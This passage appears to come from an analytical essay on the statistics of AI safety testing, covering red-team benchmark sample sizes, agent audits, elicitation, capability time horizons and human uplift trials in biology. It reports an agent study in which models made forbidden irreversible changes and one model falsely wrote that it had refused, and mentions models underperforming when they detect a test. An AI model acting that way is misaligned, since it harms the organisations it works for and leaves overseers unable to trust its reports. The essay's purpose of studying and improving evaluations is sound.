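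The all-or-nothing rule produces more false failures. If a harmless model has a 93% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it passes all of them only 23% of the time. Under this rule, a developer would need larger samples to make its harmless models less likely to fail.

### How much a clean sheet shows

Red-team benchmarks are collections of harmful requests that test whether a model will produce dangerous output. The result depends on the model's safeguards as well as its abilities, but the statistics are the same as for capability tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a result with no harmful outputs should change someone's mind.

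Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the model produces harmful output at some rate p, and that it does so half as often. If all n responses are harmless, the odds on the higher rate are multiplied by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

The table applies this to AdvBench, a widely used benchmark with 520 requests.

| Higher harm rate (p) | Chance that a model at this rate gives 520 harmless responses | Fall in the odds on the higher rate | Requests needed for a tenfold fall |
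|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7-fold | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 1.3-fold | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 1.03-fold | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003-fold | 460,514 |

A test of 520 requests that produces no harmful responses is strong evidence about harms that would occur once in 100 requests, but almost worthless as evidence about harms that would occur once in 10,000. At the 1% rate, this result provides more evidence about the rate than a single harmful response would. Below a rate of about 0.13%, a harmful response provides more.

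Kaur also audited eight evaluation suites of 250 to 2,100 items each, by assuming common harm rates and calculating what each suite could detect. At a harm rate of 1%, seven of the eight were large enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. None had 80% power to detect that one model was half as harmful as another, which would take about 3,680 requests per model. Their power ranged from 15% to 59%. A benchmark can therefore be large enough to show that a model's harm rate is below a limit but too small to show that the model is safer than its predecessor.

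The required sample size also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and considers a dangerous release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The evidence then has to shift the odds 100-fold toward safety. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean responses at a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 at a rate of 0.01%. A single minimum sample size for all dangers would be far too large for common harms or far too small for catastrophic ones.

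### One audit of an agent

AI agents can change files, databases and accounts, so an error may do lasting damage. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested how consistently they make such errors. Nine models worked through 20 tasks in a company's simulated customer-service and IT systems, usually repeating each task 8 or 16 times, for 2,128 runs in all. Every run began with a fresh copy of the database. A program compared the database before and after the run, and counted damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside its instructions. In one task, the agent was supposed to stop and wait for a committee's approval.

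No model did damage on every run of any task. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage in the development phase, a single run showed no damage 80% of the time on average. For three models that Khurdi had held back for confirmation, the figure was 57.5%, but this was based on only five combinations, fewer than the eight the study's plan required. The most capable model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage in 5 of 32 runs of the committee task. An audit of one run would miss this 84% of the time, and an auditor would need about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

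Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage often enough to study, so it was intermittent rather than rare. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often agents do damage in ordinary work. But they are a good reason to set a minimum number of repetitions per task, especially since 18 runs cost little.

The study also found a scoring problem that repeating the runs cannot fix. In 12 of 16 runs of the committee task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change and then wrote that it had refused. Anyone who scored the transcript would have recorded 12 safe refusals. In the three models kept for confirmation, the simulated company's own checking software marked 18 of 20 damaging runs of this task as successes, because it checked only whether two fields had the right values. A regulator that relies on a result cutoff therefore also needs a rule on how the developer scores the runs.

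### Many runs, few tasks

Another run of a short AI test may cost a few cents, whereas another patient in a diabetes trial could cost thousands of dollars. A developer could easily satisfy a rule that requires 300 runs by repeating a handful of tasks, but those runs would not be independent samples of what the model can do.

Suppose a model can solve a tenth of the relevant tasks and succeeds on 10% of its attempts at those, so its average success rate is 1%. The table shows how often it would fail all 300 attempts, depending on how the developer divides them among tasks.

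| Different tasks | Attempts at each | Chance of no success |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 5% |
| 100 | 3 | 6% |
| 30 | 10 | 13% |
| 10 | 30 | 37% |
| 3 | 100 | 73% |

A developer that treated the runs as independent would report the same 95% upper bound of 1% in every row. In the last row, that report would be wrong for nearly three-quarters of such models. A result cutoff makes this worse, because the developer is more likely to pass when the tasks are less varied. The regulator can require either a minimum number of different tasks or a bound that accounts for dependence between runs.

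Statisticians often make this allowance with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of related items in a group and ρ measures how similar their results are. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size. In Kaur's example, prompts come in families of 25 and ρ is only 0.1, so the design effect is 3.4. A set of 1,000 prompts then gives about as much information as 290 independent ones.

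Developers rarely publish enough data to make the correction. Kaur's example is the report on Anthropic's Claude 2, which says that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were. These figures give a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response. But a user receives only one response to a prompt, and the share of responses that are harmful can't be calculated from the published figures.

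Even with a minimum number of tasks, people can disagree about which tasks count as different. A developer could reword one hacking exercise a hundred times, and only a reviewer who understood the subject would notice. If an independent body held the tests, developers could not choose the tasks, just as makers of antibody kits could not choose what was in the government's panels.

### A hundred attempts

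Someone who wants to misuse a model can try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds at a task 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A developer who reports that a model "fails 99% of the time" may therefore be describing a model that would probably succeed for a user who keeps trying.

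The threshold rate should depend on how many attempts a misuser could make. The table assumes the regulator wants to keep the overall chance of success at or below 10%.

| Attempts available to the misuser | Highest acceptable success rate per attempt | Clean test runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 10 | 1.05% | 285 |
| 100 | 0.105% | 2,844 |
| 1,000 | 0.0105% | 28,434 |

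The developer needs about 28 times as many test runs as the misuser has attempts. This may be affordable for short tasks, but probably not for tasks that take an agent many hours.

The formula gives the worst case for a given average. If the model averages 1% because it always solves a few tasks and never solves the rest, repeated attempts don't help. The misuser also has to recognise a success. A hacker knows at once when an attempt has worked, while someone with 100 different laboratory protocols may have no easy way to tell which one is right. One way to handle both complications is to give the model 100 attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any attempt works in a way the misuser could recognise.

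A result cutoff handles the problem of repeated attempts well. Once the regulator decides how many attempts to assume, it can calculate the maximum success rate and the sample size. A design requirement alone would not help, because a developer could run 2,844 attempts, find 20 successes and still call the success rate negligible.

### Elicitation as part of the design

Weak elicitation lowers the measured success rate, and adding more runs does not correct this. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of attempts with good tools and 1% without them, and the developer must show that the rate is below 5%. In a test of 181 attempts that allows four successes, the model almost never passes with the tools and passes 96% of the time without them. Removing the tools takes far less work than making the model safe, and the developer gains by removing them when the regulation sets a cutoff for the test result.

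The EU's Code addresses this by requiring state-of-the-art elicitation, which a reviewer may find hard to verify. Kaur suggests measuring elicitation with a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the ability. The developer runs the same test on the reference model and reports how often the test elicits the ability. Makers of antibody kits similarly tested them on blood from people with confirmed infections.

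The test should also seldom give a positive result for a model without the ability. In Kaur's illustration, a team of experts runs a campaign to extract a dangerous output from a model. If such campaigns succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous ninefold. If they succeed against 85% of acceptable models instead, a failed campaign cuts the odds only 1.5-fold. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 responses, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to cut the odds ninefold. A campaign counts as one trial even if the experts send a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on earlier answers.

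A regulator could therefore require the test to detect the ability in a reference model at least 80% of the time. This requirement resembles the minimum catch rate in the persuasion model and sets a numerical standard for the test's quality without prescribing the tools. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the detection rate. However, there may be no reference model for an ability that no existing model has.

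A positive control is also less reassuring if the model under test behaves differently from the reference model. Some models may underperform when they detect a test. As Kaur points out, the detection rate measured on the reference model would then be too high, and finding no dangerous capability would be weaker evidence of its absence than the formula suggests. The remedy, as with defeat devices in diesel cars, is to vary the test conditions rather than repeat the same test.

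### Margins

A developer can also allow for weak elicitation with a safety margin, as the EU's Code requires. *Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out ways to argue that an AI system is safe, considers this argument strong when the margin is large. For example, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is so limited that evaluators can conclude without precise measurement that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also accepts the argument for models with low enough capabilities but says confidence in it should fall as results approach the threshold.

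The margin is a cutoff on test results that partly compensates for poor test design. But the developer has to guess how much better tools would help, because the results alone can't show whether the success rate would triple or rise thirtyfold. *Safety Cases* also rates the argument as weak for future systems, because a model able to automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

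### How quickly tests and cutoffs age

FDA's 1.3 limit on heart risk meant the same thing in 2018 as in 2008, but work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows that a fixed set of AI tasks can become useless within a year. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each model that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

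In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Within weeks, the larger suite was nearly too easy to measure the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, too few failures remain to estimate the limit of its ability.

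METR then added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models' abilities were also becoming harder to measure. METR's original results had shown time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace they grow eightfold in a year, which is how long the EU's Code took to go from publication to enforcement. When enforcement began, models would therefore have just reached a cutoff set at eight times their time horizon at publication.

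Forecasting does not solve the problem. In January Cotra, who has since joined METR, expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March this seemed much too low, and Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours. Cotra also thought that METR might struggle to create software tasks hard enough to measure a horizon that long.

It is hard to base a cutoff on a particular number of hours because measured time horizons depend on uncertain human completion times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With horizons doubling every four months, that would move the date on which models cross a fixed cutoff by nearly five months in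 either direction.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that required models to stay "a factor of ten below the danger level" would give much less protection if that level were 30 minutes than if it were 5 hours.

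The tests used for biological risks have become outdated in a similar way. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that models reached human level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release in 2023. Lab-Bench was released in July 2024, and by September an OpenAI model had scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the 79% scored by human experts. Developers had used both tests to assess biological abilities. Once a model scores as well as an expert on such a test, the developer can no longer use the test to argue that the model is safe, although the model is not necessarily dangerous.

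A regulator can slow this ageing by setting rules for how developers renew the tests. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models an evaluator with limited resources. It recommends dividing those resources between tests near the current limit of AI abilities, which track steady progress, and tests of much more severe abilities, which give warning of a jump. The testing schedule also matters, because developers cannot run evaluations constantly. If they test every six months and horizons double every four months, horizons nearly triple between tests, so the margin has to be at least that large.

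Harder tests are also more difficult to automate. Newsroom America reports that METR added some open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and found none useful. Such tasks will probably remain useful for longer than coding puzzles, but their results depend on the scorers' judgement, which makes a numerical cutoff harder to defend.

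### What cutoffs do better

Despite these weaknesses, a cutoff is useful because outsiders can check it. Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if its models are improving at twice the highest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

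Days later METR published its own investigation. It found that progress at Anthropic had been about twice as fast over the previous year as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the report with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra had not worked on the investigation or seen its confidential parts. An outsider would have struggled to make this comparison if the policy had promised only to respond to "significant" acceleration.

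A cutoff is easy to check only when the developer publishes the measurement behind it, and in this case the check was only partial. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Cotra could compare the published speed with the first condition, but had to rely on METR's judgment for the second, because Anthropic had withheld the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

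Cutoffs also let regulators compare developers, provided that the developers use the same tasks and similar elicitation. If two models have upper bounds of 0.5% and 8% on the same set of hacking tasks, the regulator can see which one needs attention first. Two reports that both describe "extensive testing by qualified experts" don't allow this comparison, because they could refer to very different models.

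Design requirements are easier than outcome requirements to meet without testing the model well. A developer can hire experts, spend the recommended 20 days, document every tool it used and still learn almost nothing about the model. If it must also show that the upper bound on the success rate is below a stated limit, it needs at least enough data to support that bound. Meeting the limit does not guarantee that the developer tried hard, so the regulator still needs the positive control. With both requirements, the developer must report two figures that another laboratory could try to reproduce.

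Developers do not yet publish enough for outsiders to compare test results with a limit. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Outsiders need both numbers to calculate a confidence bound, which they could then compare with the limit.

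## Human trials of AI assistance in biology

An automated test measures what a model can do by itself, but a person who misuses a model still has to carry out the work. Some developers and researchers therefore run *uplift trials*, which measure how much a model helps people. They randomly assign participants to use either an AI model and the internet or the internet alone, and give both groups the same tasks. The *uplift* is how much better the group with the model performs.

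Like a maker of generic drugs, a developer hopes to find no difference, so "no significant uplift" in a small trial can look like a pass. OpenAI reported such a result in January 2024 from an early trial with 100 participants.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which took place in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and were offered 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. In one group, 77 participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

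The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

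Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had 90% power to detect that difference, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% to detect a tripling.

A simplified version shows the problem. Suppose there are 75 people per group and 5% succeed without AI. If AI raises the rate to 15%, a standard two-sided test at the 5% level misses the increase 47% of the time. The one-sided exact test that Hong and colleagues used would miss it about 41% of the time. If exactly 5% succeed in both groups, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the difference is

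1.645 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 75) = 0.059

or about 6 percentage points. A doubling of the success rate would add only 5 points, so the trial cannot rule it out.

Other measures in the trial suggest a modest benefit. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. But it supports a design requirement that trials record partial progress, since a pass/fail count discards most of the information when nearly everyone fails.

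The results also depended on how the analysis handled dropouts. The main analysis counted as failures 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, which diluted the measured effect, as including dropouts does in drug trials. On one task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended regularly, 80% and 63% succeeded, a significant difference (p = 0.025).

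Results can be very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. The same may be true in the laboratory, where 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. The result of an uplift trial therefore depends on how well the participants, as well as the developer, elicit the model's capabilities, and Hong and colleagues gave their participants only four hours of training.

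### Three rules applied to one trial

A regulator could judge the laboratory trial in several ways. The table uses the published two-sided 95% intervals, so each upper bound is slightly stricter than a one-sided 95% bound.

| Rule | Requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | p above 0.05 | 0.759 | Pass |
| Minimum power, judged on the plan | 80% for the expected effect | 90% | Pass |
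| Minimum power, judged afterwards | 80% for a doubling of the odds | 36% | Fail |
| Upper bound on the difference | Below 10 points | 6.9 points | Pass |
| Upper bound on the difference | Below 5 points | 6.9 points | Fail |
| Upper bound on the ratio | Below 2 | 2.62 | Fail |

Much weaker trials would also have met the first rule. Earlier laboratory studies had at most ten participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a typical example, describes a pilot that its researchers acknowledged was too small to give significant results. With five people per group and no successes in the control group, at least four of the five people with AI would have to succeed for the difference to be significant.

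A power rule with a stated effect would reject such a pilot. But if the regulator judges power after the trial, a much larger study can also fail because of a success rate that nobody could have predicted. As with generic drugs, a limit on the upper bound makes a separate power rule unnecessary. The computer-based trial would fail under the first rule and under any of these limits on the ratio, because even the lower bound on its ratio is above 2.

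### How much help is acceptable?

The bound rule needs a margin, and no official one exists. A regulator could start with the survey of experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. A regulator that considered this doubling unacceptable would have to set the margin well below five. The laboratory trial rules out a fivefold uplift for the people and models it tested.

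A margin can be set in percentage points or as a ratio, and the choice greatly changes the required sample size. The table shows roughly how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of passing if the model gives no help, using one-sided 95% bounds.

| Success rate without AI | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points | Margin of a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 235 | 489 |
| 20% | 198 | 792 | 103 |

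A margin in percentage points is easier to meet when the tasks are very hard. If none of the 75 people with AI succeeds, the upper bound on their success rate is 3.9%, so the uplift is within a 5-point margin. This result is reassuring if the tasks are as hard as the real activity. But a developer could get the same result by choosing harder tasks or allowing too little time.

A ratio margin removes this advantage, because a trial with no successes puts no upper limit on the ratio. The developer then needs tasks that a reasonable number of people can complete, just as makers of diabetes drugs needed patients likely to have heart attacks. But if the tasks are so easy that 60% of people succeed without AI, the rate cannot double, and every model would pass in a large enough trial. A regulator that sets a ratio margin should therefore also require a control-group success rate of, say, 10% to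 40%.

Neither form of margin shows whether participants used the model well. Adding a third group coached by a human expert would help. If that group did no better than the internet group, the trial could not have detected useful help from a model either.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) applies a threshold to the results of a randomised trial with 527 teams in three groups, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Uplift was below the threshold overall but slightly above it for radiological risks. Biological risks were of least concern.

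### What developers conclude from their own trials

In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic. Participants in groups of 8 to 10 spent up to two days drafting a plan for misuse. The uplift was 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold. Adding safeguards for this reason puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a bound rule does, although Anthropic also based the decision on other tests.

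In April 2026, Anthropic used a numerical cutoff for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs wrote a detailed procedure, and graders checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make it unworkable. Anthropic would consider the model's performance notable if the group using it averaged fewer than 1.8 failures. The 12 people in that group averaged 4.3, so the model passed. But they did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet, so the model would have failed a "no significant difference" rule. The cutoff limits how well people perform with the model, regardless of how much the model contributes.

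The cutoff applies to a point estimate from a small group. If the true average for a model's users were 1.5 failures, with a standard deviation of 1.2, a group of 12 would still average 1.8 or more about one time in five. Mythos Preview's result was probably far enough from the cutoff that this didn't matter. But small groups also make comparisons between models unreliable. Users of Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, while users of the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Chance or the Opus 4.5 group's extra day could explain the reversal.

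In a second trial, ten participants each drafted a plan with Mythos Preview. None of the plans was both credible and substantially improved by the model, though Anthropic would have considered even one notable. The trial used the same sampling plan as testing ten packs of infant food, and its result puts an upper bound of 26% on the share of such people who could succeed.

In some exercises, the warning sign is finding no difference between people with and without specialist knowledge. In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 by pairing biologists with experts in using AI and giving them a defensive research problem. Two of the three teams without a specialist in the subject outperformed all three teams with one. Anthropic called this its strongest single sign that the model might substitute for rare expertise. If specialist knowledge made no difference, teams without specialists would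 take the top two places by chance 20% of the time. A small, noisy exercise of this kind can count against the developer, because it is less likely to show that specialists still have an advantage.

By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, although it was not certain that the model could. It judged that the model had not reached its higher threshold, for replacing world-leading specialists, partly because the model produced few new ideas and made mistakes that only experts would catch. OpenAI has taken a similar approach to the lower level of risk, treating the GPT-5.6 models it released in August 2026 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry.

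A developer that already assumes its model is dangerous and applies the safeguards has less need for a trial of novices. Anthropic says it may also skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. For its most capable models, the open question is whether they reach the higher threshold. Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define in original research (METR, 2026).

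### Trials that outlast the models

The laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. The largest diabetes trials cost more than a hundred times as much. METR considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. Even so, a trial with 489 people per group would cost about $12 million if costs rose in proportion, though the actual cost would probably be lower because many costs are fixed. Each participant would also need laboratory space for up to 156 hours.

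Timing is a bigger problem. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and participants gained access to some partway through. The results appeared six months after the last session. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, based on the participants' transcripts. In one example, a 2026 model gave the right advice where an earlier one had failed. The trial's reassuring result may therefore be weak evidence about current models, and a larger sample would not have changed that.

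A rule requiring a trial with several hundred participants for every new model would leave most models untested until after their successors were released. METR proposes trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with quicker automated tests for every release in between. This plan assumes that developers can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, which they cannot do once they have published its weights.

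Testing several models in one trial also reduces the number of participants needed, because the models can share a control group. With a margin of 5 points and a 5% success rate without AI, four separate trials would need 1,880 people, while a single trial with four AI groups and one control group would need 1,175. The regulator could set the margin and let it determine the sample size, but it would also need to set an expiry date for a pass, because a finding of little help applies only to the models in the trial. A finding of substantial help is likely to hold for more capable successors.
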